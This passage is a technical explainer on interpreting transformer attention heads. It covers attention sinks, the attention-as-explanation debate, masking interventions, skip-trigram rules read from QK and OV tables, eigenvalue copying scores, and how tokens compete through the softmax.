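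Kobayashi and colleagues showed how much the correction can matter in BERT, a 12-layer model that has MLP layers and attends forwards as well as backwards. Earlier work had found very large attention weights on commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the value-weighted contributions of these tokens were generally small. For separators, the attention weight and the vector's norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give the token more attention where its vector was shorter. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but attention weights showed no such trend with word frequency.

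The separator acts as a resting position, a token with a small value vector that absorbs a head's unneeded attention. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, a special token at the start of every text served this purpose. Induction heads attended to it, and did nothing, when there was no earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the start token always has a score of 4 and twenty other tokens have scores of 0. The start token then gets 73% of the attention. If one of the twenty matches the head's query and its score rises to 8, that token gets 98% and the start token only 2%. The first column therefore dominates most rows of such a head's raw attention pattern, although the head adds almost nothing at those positions.

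A single text can't show how a head usually behaves, so researchers also average patterns over many texts. Averaging by relative offset gives

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{i,\,i-k} ,$$

where the sum runs over $N$ destinations and $k$ is the distance back to the source. $S_1$ is the previous-token score. One can also average by token identity, for example by adding up all the weight that goes to commas. Both kinds of average need a baseline. A head that attended equally to all available tokens would still have a previous-token score of about 0.035 on texts of 128 tokens, and commas would get more attention than rare words simply because there are more of them. An average also hides variation. A previous-token score of 0.5 could come from a head that always puts half its attention on the previous token, or from one that puts all of it there half the time.

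Averaging attention by offset reveals heads that are mainly positional, meaning they prefer certain distances largely regardless of the tokens there. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token and somewhat to the current token and the one two back. They often saw previous-token heads but never a head that attended specifically two tokens back. Such a head may be of little use because two previous-token heads in successive layers can already pass information that far.

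A high previous-token score doesn't prove that a head is positional, since neighbouring words often belong together. A head that attends from "York" to "New" because of the words would also have a higher score. Random token sequences break up such pairs, so a preference that persists on them must come from position.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about whether attention weights explain predictions began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer on top of such a network, used to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights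 should change the predictions.

The first test compared a ranking of the words by attention weight with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The other used leave-one-out, which removes a word and measures how much the output changes. A rank correlation of 1 means complete agreement. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. When a simpler model processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

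For the second test, they changed the attention weights of a trained model. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and found them for many texts. In one negative review, the model made the same prediction when its attention was moved from mostly "waste" to mostly "was". They concluded that presenting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

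Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view by removing attention weights. When they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, the classification usually stayed the same. Removing the largest weight tended to have more effect than removing a random one, but many large weights had almost no effect. They then ranked the weights and removed them in order until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on more than half the texts. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

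In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A model's layers are trained together, so substituting weights that its attention mechanism never produced breaks the connection under study. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom because an average film review had 179 weights and only one output score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

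Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. They first replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words. On one news dataset, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention contributed too little there to settle the dispute with this dataset. Next, they trained a whole model to match the original predictions with different attention patterns. These patterns were less extreme than those found for each text separately. Finally, they used the patterns as fixed weights in a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative. In one medical task, however, the alternative worked as well as the original.

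Later results narrowed the original claim without overturning it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary in this way failed to produce different attention on question answering and sentence inference. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares only the part of the attention weights that affects the output. When an alternative pattern gave nearly the same predictions as the original, this part was nearly the same too. But a 2026 review, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argues that a model's output doesn't uniquely determine its attention.

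The six-token model shows why. In the text "keep keep in", both copies of "keep" have the same column in the OV table, so moving all the attention from one to the other leaves every logit unchanged. Each "keep" had an attention weight of 0.49 and did add 0.98 to the logit for "mind" in that run, but we can't infer that predicting "mind" required either copy in particular. Attention weights help describe how the model arrived at its output, but we need an intervention to support a claim about what it would have done otherwise.

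### When a pattern can be trusted

Elhage and colleagues argue that in attention-only models, a head's attention pattern is straightforward to interpret when the head acts alone, meaning that it takes its input from the token embeddings and affects the prediction only through its own output. The vector at the source position then contains information about only the source token, and the OV table gives the effect of attending to that token. All heads in a one-layer model work this way. The studies of recurrent networks fit this account, since attention agreed better with other measures when each word's vector contained information about only that word.

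Composition, where a later head uses an earlier head's output, causes trouble in two ways. An earlier head may have changed what is at the source position. If it copied information about "keep" to the position of "it", a later head that attends to "it" may be using "keep". A common remedy, attention rollout, follows attention through the layers by multiplying the matrices

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right) ,$$

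where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and $I$ stands for the information that stays in place. But this treats all attention as passing on vectors unchanged. In terms of the path expansion, it replaces every $W_{OV}$ by the identity, so it can't detect small value vectors or heads that lower a logit.

An earlier head may also affect where a later head attends. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier and "Harry" is the current token, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter". Its attention pattern helps identify the source of the prediction, but it attends there only because a previous-token head has recorded at the position of "Potter" that "Harry" came before. The earlier "Harry" is therefore essential to the prediction, even though it gets little attention from the induction head and makes no logit contribution through this route.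 The previous-token head's pattern alone shows only that the head attends one token back, not how it affects the prediction.

Gradients don't reliably fill this gap. When one token has nearly all the attention, the softmax is saturated and a small change in the score has almost no effect. For a single head, the gradient of a logit with respect to the score of token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(o_j - \bar{o}) ,$$

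where $o_j$ is the token's OV entry for the candidate and $\bar{o}$ is the average entry over all sources, weighted by attention. In the six-token example, the gradient of "mind" with respect to the score of "keep" is 0.16. If the score were 8 instead of 3, the weight would be 0.999 and the gradient only 0.001, although "keep" would then contribute almost 2 to the logit. Elhage and colleagues warn that this can hide the token before the one that an induction head attends to, because that token acts through the key.

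Jain and Wallace avoided this problem by holding the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, but this leaves out any influence a token has on where the model attends. The integrated gradients method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input to the real one, so it includes the region before saturation. According to Ferrando and colleagues, however, there are proofs that even this method can fail to predict how a model would respond to a changed input.

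### Masking a source token

The direct way to check whether a prediction depends on a token is to stop the model from attending to it.

1. Run the model normally and record the logits and probabilities.
2. Set the token's attention score to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero.
3. Let the softmax distribute the attention over the remaining tokens.
4. Run the rest of the model and compare the results.

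With "keep" masked, "it" and "in" each get half the attention and add nothing to any logit, so the prediction is the same as without the head. The probability of "mind" falls from 0.73 to about 0.38 and that of "bay" from 0.10 to 0.05, so "mind" is still 7.4 times as likely. This matches the attribution, in which "keep" contributes zero to the difference between their logits.

Serrano and Smith point out that without renormalising, the output of the attention layer would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Renormalised attention is a more natural input, although it may still be unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally requires that faithful attribution scores predict the effects of interventions, and that training has prepared the model for those interventions. Ordinary language models aren't trained with single tokens missing from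 their attention. Deleting the word from the text has a similar problem, and it also shifts the positions of the words that follow. Masking can't completely remove the current token, because its embedding still supplies the query and the direct path.

Even in a one-layer model, masking a token can give a different number from its logit contribution. For a single head, masking token $j$ lowers the logit by

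$$A_j\,(o_j - \bar{o}_{-j}) ,$$

where $\bar{o}_{-j}$ is the average OV entry of the other tokens, weighted by their attention. The logit contribution is just $A_j o_j$. The two agree in "keep it in" because the other tokens' entries are zero. In "keep keep in", each "keep" contributes 0.98 to "mind", but masking one of them lowers the logit by only 0.05, since the other takes over its attention. Masking both lowers it by 1.95.

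Masking a token can also change a logit to which the token contributes nothing. Suppose a head has 90% of its attention on a resting token with an OV entry of zero and 10% on "keep" with an entry of 2. Masking the resting token sends all the attention to "keep" and raises the logit by 1.8. If we instead removed a token's contribution without redistributing its attention, the logit in a one-layer model would always change by the amount of that contribution.

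Deeper models add further reasons for disagreement. In the induction example, masking the earlier "Harry" in the previous-token head can stop the induction head from finding its target, even though "Harry" contributes nothing directly. Masking can also have too small an effect, because later heads sometimes compensate, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as self-repair. Suppose an early head adds 1.8 to the correct answer's logit, and a later head adds 1.5 only when that contribution is missing. Masking the source token for the early head then lowers the logit by 0.3. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note the related problem of redundancy, where removing either of two parts that do the same work may change little, while removing both changes a lot.

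The result therefore depends on which attention links the mask covers. Masking "keep" only for the last position leaves any copies that earlier heads have made at other positions, so preventing those copies requires masking it for every later position. To detect compensation, one can repeat the masked run with the outputs of all later heads held at their original values. In the two-head example, the logit then falls by the full 1.8 instead of 0.3, which shows that the later head made up 1.5.

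## Reading rules from the weights of a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, each head's QK and OV tables together give rules that apply across texts, whereas attributions concern one text at a time. The rules have the form "A ... B, then C", meaning that when A occurs earlier in the text and B is the current token, the logit of C changes. Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram, after the skip-grams in earlier work on word embeddings. They describe a one-layer model as a bigram model (the direct path) plus a skip-trigram model for each head. This description is slightly too simple because source tokens compete for a head's attention, which lets the model compute more than a set of separate skip-trigrams.

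### Joining two lists

The source token A appears in both tables, so the reading starts there.

1. Choose a head and a source token A.
2. Take A's column in the QK table and list the destination tokens B with the largest entries. These are the current tokens from which the head should attend most strongly to A.
3. Take A's column in the OV table and list the tokens C with the largest entries. These are the next tokens whose logits rise most when the head attends to A.
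4. Join each B with each C to get the skip-trigrams "A ... B, then C".

The procedure needs only one column of each table, which the thin factors give with about 3.2 million multiplications.

*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* describes an example from the 2021 work that starts from the source token "perfect". The destination tokens that attended strongly to "perfect" were "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". The head mostly raised the logit of "perfect" itself, and to a lesser degree those of "super", "absolute" and "pure". Pairing each destination token with each of these four outputs gives sixteen skip-trigrams, such as "perfect ... looks perfect".

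A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion possible skip-trigrams per head, and a reader can look at only a few. Elhage and colleagues chose the source tokens in their main examples because they showed interesting behaviour. For each source, they listed the top entries in order and marked any they skipped. Because the sources were selected, the examples show that such rules exist but not how common each kind is. The team also published the largest entries of several models without any selection.

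One can also start from the token to be predicted. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) did this for the quotation mark in a one-layer model trained on simple stories. The model also had a bilinear MLP layer, which multiplies pairs of inputs, so its weights show directly how an earlier token and the current token jointly affect a chosen output. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired an earlier verb of speech, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon as the current token. Several heads helped to close the quotation, and the most important one responded to an earlier quotation mark when the current token was punctuation.

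### What the one-layer models had learned

Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' models used much of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits raised the logit of the token the head attended to and, less strongly, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK circuits limited this to places where the copied token was plausible. The head in the example attends to "perfect" from "looks" and "is", which "perfect" can easily follow, so it rarely promotes the word where it would be ungrammatical.

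The direct path also helps predict which words follow "looks", but it adds the same amount to the logit for "perfect" there in every text. The copying head adds to that logit only if "perfect" has already appeared. This is useful because a word that occurs once in a text is likely to occur again. The team regards this copying as a primitive form of in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt its predictions to the text it is given.

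Some of the copying handles words that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits inconsistently. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the beginning of the word after it. A fairly rare name such as " Ralph" may then be a single token when a space precedes it, but the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, as at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. Some heads partly specialised in this case. From the fragment "R", they attended to earlier tokens that could be the complete word, such as " Ralph", and raised the logit of "alph".

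An induction head in a deeper model does something similar, but it can continue any repeated pair of tokens. The one-layer model can finish "Ralph" only because a single token contains the whole name and the tables have entries for that token.

Other rules reflected the formats in the training data. If "lambda" had appeared earlier, one head raised the logit for "lambda" when the current token was "$\", as in "$\lambda", which produces the Greek letter in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Another head did the same for "nbsp" after ">&", as in the HTML code for a non-breaking space. Such rules depend on how the tokenizer handles symbols. It merges runs of spaces, so a single token can indicate how far a line of code is indented. It also separates a backslash from the letters that follow, so in LaTeX the token after a backslash has to belong to a command.

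Some entries look like noise without the right background knowledge. The rule "Israel ... K, then nes" makes sense only to readers who know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions. This helps readers recognise meaningful rules, but it can also tempt them to see meaning in an accidental entry.

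### Bugs from the factored form

The reading procedure joins every destination on one list with every next token on the other. A head has no way to do otherwise. For a given attention pattern, its effect on a logit is

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c) ,$$

where $f_1(a,b)$ is the attention weight from destination $b$ to source $a$, and $f_2(a,c)$ is the OV entry for source $a$ and next token $c$. No factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together.

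The example that Elhage and colleagues give is a head that should help with both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Ideally, "keep" would have these effects:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | +2 | 0 |
| "at" | 0 | +2 |

No single head can produce this table. To raise "mind" after "in", the head must attend to "keep" from "in", so $f_1(\text{keep}, \text{in})$ is positive. To raise "bay" after "at", it must have a positive OV entry $f_2(\text{keep}, \text{bay})$. Its effect on "bay" after "in" is the product of these two positive numbers, so it can't be zero. By the same argument with the words exchanged, the head also supports "keep ... at mind".

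The team calls these unwanted combinations bugs and often saw them in the expanded tables, including among personal names and the names of components in a software library. They suspect that the model still benefits overall, because raising the good phrases helps its predictions more than raising the bad ones hurts them. Because attention weights are never negative, a head also can't raise "mind" when it attends to "keep" from one destination and lower "mind" when it attends to "keep" from another.

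The direct path can repair much of the damage, because its entries do depend on the current token and the next one together. In the six-token model from earlier, the direct path adds 1 to "mind" and subtracts 1 from "bay" after "in". Suppose that "at" has the same attention scores as "in", adds nothing through the head, and has the opposite entries in the direct path. The logits then come out as follows:

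| Text | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep it in", head alone | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| "keep it in", with direct path | 2.82 | 0.82 |
| "keep it at", head alone | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| "keep it at", with direct path | 0.82 | 2.82 |

With the direct path included, the right word is 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one in both phrases. This only partly hides the bug, because the head still raises the probability of "bay" after "in" from 0.05 to 0.10. A more negative entry in the direct path could offset this, but it would lower the probability of "bay" after "in" in every text, even those without "keep".

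The repair also fails if another source token calls for the opposite preference. For a single source $a$ that affects these two words, the difference between their logits is

$$\ell_{\text{mind}} - \ell_{\text{bay}} = D_b + f_1(a,b)\, g(a) ,$$

where $D_b$ is the difference that the direct path makes and $g(a)$ is the difference between the two OV entries. In the example $D_b$ is +2 for "in" and −2 for "at". A source that required "bay" after "in" would need a negative $g(a)$. If the same source also required "mind" after "at", it would need a positive one. One head can't satisfy both, but two can: one attends to the source from "in" and raises "bay", while the other attends to it from "at" and raises "mind". A model with twelve heads therefore has some room for exceptions, which all its source tokens have to share.

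Elhage and colleagues saw the bugs as an early demonstration that interpretability can explain model failures that look incomprehensible from outside. They did not measure how much the bugs add to the loss. They also left open whether larger models have such bugs, though other effects would presumably hide some of them there. The weights alone don't show which entries are bugs. "Keep ... in bay" is encoded in the same way as the model's correct skip-trigrams, and we need to know English to see that it's a mistake.

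### Eigenvalues of the OV circuit

Looking for large entries covers only a tiny part of a table, so researchers also want numbers that summarise the whole table. Copying is a good behaviour to summarise this way because the rows and columns of the OV table list the same vocabulary, and a copying head connects each token mainly with itself.

Elhage and colleagues use the table's eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of the OV table $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if

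$$M v = \lambda v , \qquad M = W_U W_{OV} W_E .$$

The eigenvector $v$ assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary. If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to tokens in proportion to these numbers changes their logits in the same proportions, scaled by $\lambda$. Very roughly, the eigenvector corresponds to a set of tokens that raise one another's logits. The set might be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as one word with and without a capital letter.

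Most eigenvectors have negative entries as well, and attention weights can't be negative. Such an eigenvector describes a shift of attention from one set of tokens to another. Take a table with two tokens,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} ,$$

in which each token raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. One eigenvector is $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 3. The other is $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 1. It means that moving 0.1 of the attention from the second token to the first raises the first logit by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. In a real model, the two sets might be singular and plural words. Moving attention towards the plural words would then raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones.

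Tables that don't copy tend to have some negative or imaginary eigenvalues. If each of two tokens raises only the other's logit, the matrix is $\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. If the first token raises the second's logit and the second lowers the first's, the matrix is $\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$, a rotation with eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$.

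We would expect a random matrix to have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, many of them complex. The OV circuits of the team's models showed this pattern at random initialisation, but after training many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which was consistent with inspection of the largest table entries.

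TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, turns the eigenvalues into a score for each head:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|} .$$

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum, so the score is real. The three matrices above score 1, 0 and 0. The library's tutorial calls the formula "a bit of a hack" that seems to work well in practice.

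The calculation is fast because it needs only the 64 by 64 product of the table's two factors in reverse order. The documentation of TransformerLens' *FactoredMatrix* class gives a one-line proof that this product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the table. If $BAv = kv$, then $AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k(Av)$, so $Av$ is an eigenvector of $AB$ with the same eigenvalue. The library's tutorial scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, which has MLP layers, in a few seconds. It also computes the score from $W_{OV}$ alone, without the embedding and unembedding. The two versions are highly correlated across heads, with some outliers that the tutorial does not explain.

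Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that each token raises its own logit. Consider

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -3 & -1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so its copying score is 1. But attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 2 and lowers the second token's logit by 1 (second column). The head promotes the first token whichever of the two it attends to.

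This happens because the eigenvectors, $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$, point in almost the same direction. The second token on its own is $2\,(1,-1) - (2,-3)$. The table doubles the first part and leaves the other unchanged, which gives $4\,(1,-1) - (2,-3) = (2,-1)$. If a table is symmetric, its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and positive eigenvalues force every diagonal entry to be positive. OV tables need not be symmetric, so Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a matrix copies on average, but not as proof that it copies every token.

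### Testing the diagonal and the top-ranked tokens

A more direct test is to look at the diagonal of the OV table, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. In the one-layer models, these entries tended strongly to be positive. This test is closely related to the eigenvalue test because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum (the trace).

*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the trace instead of counting positive eigenvalues because it takes less computation. It treats a positive trace as a sign that positive eigenvalues outnumber negative ones. This can be wrong, since eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 give a trace of 7 although three of the four are negative. *ReDeEP* also cites Gershgorin's theorem, which guarantees that every eigenvalue lies within a certain distance of some diagonal entry.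 That distance is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. With 50,000 tokens and other entries averaging just 0.01 in absolute value, it would be about 500, too large for the theorem to help determine the signs. The reversed product gives the exact eigenvalues with little computation, so there is seldom a reason to use the trace instead for a head's OV table.

The trace can also be positive when most tokens lower their own logits. This happens, for example, if one token raises its own logit by 1,000 and 999 others each lower theirs by 1. Counting the positive diagonal entries avoids this problem. In the two-by-two counterexample, the count shows that only one of the two tokens raises its own logit.

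Adding a constant to every entry in a column of the OV table doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the diagonal and the eigenvalues. For example, a head that adds 1 to every logit wherever it attends has no effect on the predictions. Yet all its diagonal entries are positive, and its only nonzero eigenvalue equals the size of the vocabulary, which gives it a perfect copying score. Subtracting each column's average before either test removes the problem.

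The top-$k$ test needs no such correction, because it uses only the ranking within each column. It measures how often a token is among the $k$ tokens whose logits it raises most. With $k = 1$, the token must raise its own logit more than any other. A larger $k$ allows for near-copies, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. The test ignores the size of these effects, so a head can pass even when they are too small to matter.

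Gross and colleagues trained small models to output the largest of four numbers. Their main model passed the strict version of the test for every number above 5, since attending to such a number raised its logit more than any other number's logit, but failed for the numbers from 0 to 5. When four numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 63, the largest is 5 or less only about once in 13,000 cases, so training did little to correct these entries. A test that counts all tokens equally gives such rare cases as much weight as common ones.

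Reversing the ranking identifies heads that suppress the tokens they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined one such head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 Small. The study included the first MLP layer in the table because a late head doesn't receive raw token embeddings. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. The table alone can't show which tokens the head attends to in practice, so the study also examined pairs of tokens in web text where the head's attention was strong. In 78% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

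A top-$k$ test can also check for rules other than copying. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which studied a model with MLP layers, passed the model's vector for the last token of a sequence through a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. It then counted how often a chosen token was among the top five. If the chosen token is the number after the last one in the prompt, this tests whether the head continues a sequence. The same test would suit the " Ralph" heads, since " Ralph" raises the logit of "alph", which is an off-diagonal entry.

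Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalue, diagonal and top-$k$ tests all indicated copying in their models. They considered none of these tests a fully robust definition of copying, but kept the eigenvalues as their standard summary. One difficulty is that copying has no sharp boundary. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head might fail a top-$k$ test on individual tokens even though it copies meaningful information.

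### Limits of reading entries one by one

The second step of the reading procedure, which ranks destination tokens for a given source, can rank them wrongly because the rows of the QK table have no common scale. Suppose that in the six-token model, every entry in the row for "it" is 5. The column for "keep" then has 5 for "it" and 3 for "in", so the procedure ranks "it" first. Yet in "keep it", attention from "it" is split equally between "keep" and "it", while in "keep it in", 91% of the attention from "in" goes to "keep".

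Subtracting each row's average would put the two destinations in the right order here. In a real model, the result depends on the choice of average, since the plain average over the vocabulary includes thousands of rare tokens that rarely compete for attention. The OV list doesn't have this problem, because all its entries come from one column and affect the same set of logits.

Another limit is that different heads can implement the same rule. If two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV tables affects the logits. Each could raise the logit of "mind" by 1 when it attends to "keep", or one could raise it by 2 and the other by 0, and the predictions would be identical. So a zero in one head's table doesn't show that the model lacks the rule, since another head may implement it. The same difficulty arises in any linear regression with correlated inputs, where the fit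 may assign an effect to either of two inputs that usually occur together.

A rule with a large entry does not necessarily matter, since *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* finds helpful and harmful weights at every size.

### Whether a one-layer model is fully understood

Elhage and colleagues say that whether one-layer attention-only transformers are fully understood depends on what "fully understood" means. They compare their knowledge of these models to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights, or to understanding how one queries a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, and every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens.

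"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares the model to a compressed Chinese room, after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions without knowing the language. Expanding the weights leaves "a giant pile of cards". The researchers hoped that matrix decompositions would condense the tables further, but concluded that until someone finds a good summary, the model contains far too much information for a person to keep in mind.

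## How tokens compete for a head's attention

A one-layer model is more than a set of separate skip-trigrams because the softmax divides one total of attention among all the source tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the destination and the source, but the softmax denominator has a term for every token the head can attend to. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) states in a lemma that if a text gains a token and the other scores stay the same, none of the existing weights can rise. A token can therefore change a prediction just by taking attention away from others, even if its own column in the OV table contains only zeros.

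### A task that separate rules cannot solve

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris constructed a task to show that one-layer models can do more than add up skip-trigrams. The training text consists of four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter from the first three. The last letter is the exclusive-or of the first two, so neither of them gives any information about it on its own.

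In a sum of separate rules, the logit of T minus the logit of F is a constant $k$ for the current token Q, plus one amount for each earlier letter. The four strings then require

$$u_A + u_C + k > 0, \qquad u_B + u_D + k > 0,$$
$$u_A + u_D + k < 0, \qquad u_B + u_C + k < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives $u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + 2k > 0$. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is less than zero, so no choice of amounts works. Rules that use position don't help, since each letter always occurs in the same place. Such a model does best by giving T and F equal probability, with a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

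Two attention heads solve the task. From Q, the first head has scores of 6 for B, 3 for C and D, and 0 for A and Q. Its OV table adds 5 to the logit of T for C and 5 to the logit of F for D, and the other columns are zero. In "ACQ", the attention on C is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^0 + e^3 + e^0} = \frac{20.1}{22.1} = 0.91 ,$$

and in "BCQ" it is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^6 + e^3 + e^0} = \frac{20.1}{424.5} = 0.05 .$$

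The head therefore gives the right answer when the first letter is A and does almost nothing when it is B. The second head handles strings that start with B. Its scores are 6 for A and 0 for B, and its OV table links C with F and D with T.

| Text | First head adds | Second head adds | Logit of T minus logit of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ACQ" | 4.55 to T | 0.24 to F | +4.31 |
| "ADQ" | 4.55 to F | 0.24 to T | −4.31 |
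| "BCQ" | 0.24 to T | 4.55 to F | −4.31 |
| "BDQ" | 0.24 to F | 4.55 to T | +4.31 |

If T and F are the only candidates, the right answer has a probability of 0.987 in all four cases, and the loss is 0.013 nats. Shlegeris used scores of 100,000 and −100,000, which make the attention all or nothing, but the task doesn't need such extreme weights.

In the first head, B affects the prediction by taking attention away from C. B receives 95% of the attention in "BCQ", although its own logit contribution is zero. Replacing B with A raises the contribution of C from 0.24 to 4.55. Looking only for large entries in the head's OV table would miss this effect. In this head, B acts like the resting positions described earlier, except that it appears only in some texts, so its presence carries information.

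A single head could not solve this task. Let $o_j$ be the difference between source token $j$'s OV entries for T and F, and let $D$ be the corresponding difference in the direct path. Multiplying the logit difference by the softmax denominator gives

$$\Big(\sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)(\ell_T - \ell_F) = \sum_j e^{s_j}(o_j + D) .$$

The right side has one term per source token, like a sum of separate rules. The factor on the left is always positive, so the logit difference has the same sign as the right side and must satisfy the same four contradictory inequalities. Two heads have different denominators, so the argument no longer applies.

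Even with one head, the size of a token's effect depends on the other tokens in the context. Shlegeris imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. If the head also attends strongly to Python keywords but adds nothing to the logits from them, it has little effect in computer code. For example, if a noun has an attention score of 3 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the noun gets 67% of the attention. Adding one keyword with a score of 9 reduces this to about 0.2%. The head's skip-trigrams for nouns would not show this reduction, because none of them would include the keyword.

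Every source token contributes to the softmax denominator, so the interaction isn't limited to pairs of tokens. Shlegeris argues that whatever limit we set on the number of tokens in each rule, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that no sum of such rules can.

### Competing rules

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues, welcomed the example but kept the skip-trigram as the basic unit. He compared the competition between skip-trigrams to proteins competing to bind to the same partner. Each protein has some tendency to bind to the partner, but a protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one. A table of these tendencies is still correct, as long as its reader remembers that blocking can occur. In the example, "C ... Q, then T" is a real rule of the first head, and B blocks it.

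Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but hadn't realised this could produce such behaviour. He also thought Shlegeris might have read a stronger claim into the 2021 work than the team intended. Its phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant that the heads are independent of each other, not that the rules within a head are.

Shlegeris and Olah agree that the tables and the softmax formula together give every prediction of a one-layer model exactly. They disagree about what it takes to understand a parameter. Shlegeris holds that we understand a parameter only if we can tell its role without knowing the other parameters or the data. The first head's score of 6 for B fails this test. It blocks C and D because their scores are only 3. If their scores were 9, B would get about 5% of the attention and block almost nothing. Olah holds that the full table of scores explains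 the mechanism, including on unusual texts, and that we can derive from it which rules block which on a given kind of text. Which data an explanation should cover is a separate dispute.

It is also unclear how much competition matters in trained language models. Shlegeris mentioned an early investigation in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model fairly well but not excellently, though he gave no figures. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that later research at Anthropic contained a mistake, and speculates that the skip-trigram picture led to it. The team had studied a toy task that seemed to need more heads than the model had, and concluded that the model was fitting several rules into overlapping heads. According to the critics, two heads can solve the task exactly if one copies what it attends to and the other suppresses it.

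### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A list of rules can fully describe a head only if some of the rules include competition. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) propose three types of rule in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* and extract them from GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers. Their rules connect features instead of tokens. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite each vector inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is its coefficient in the sum.

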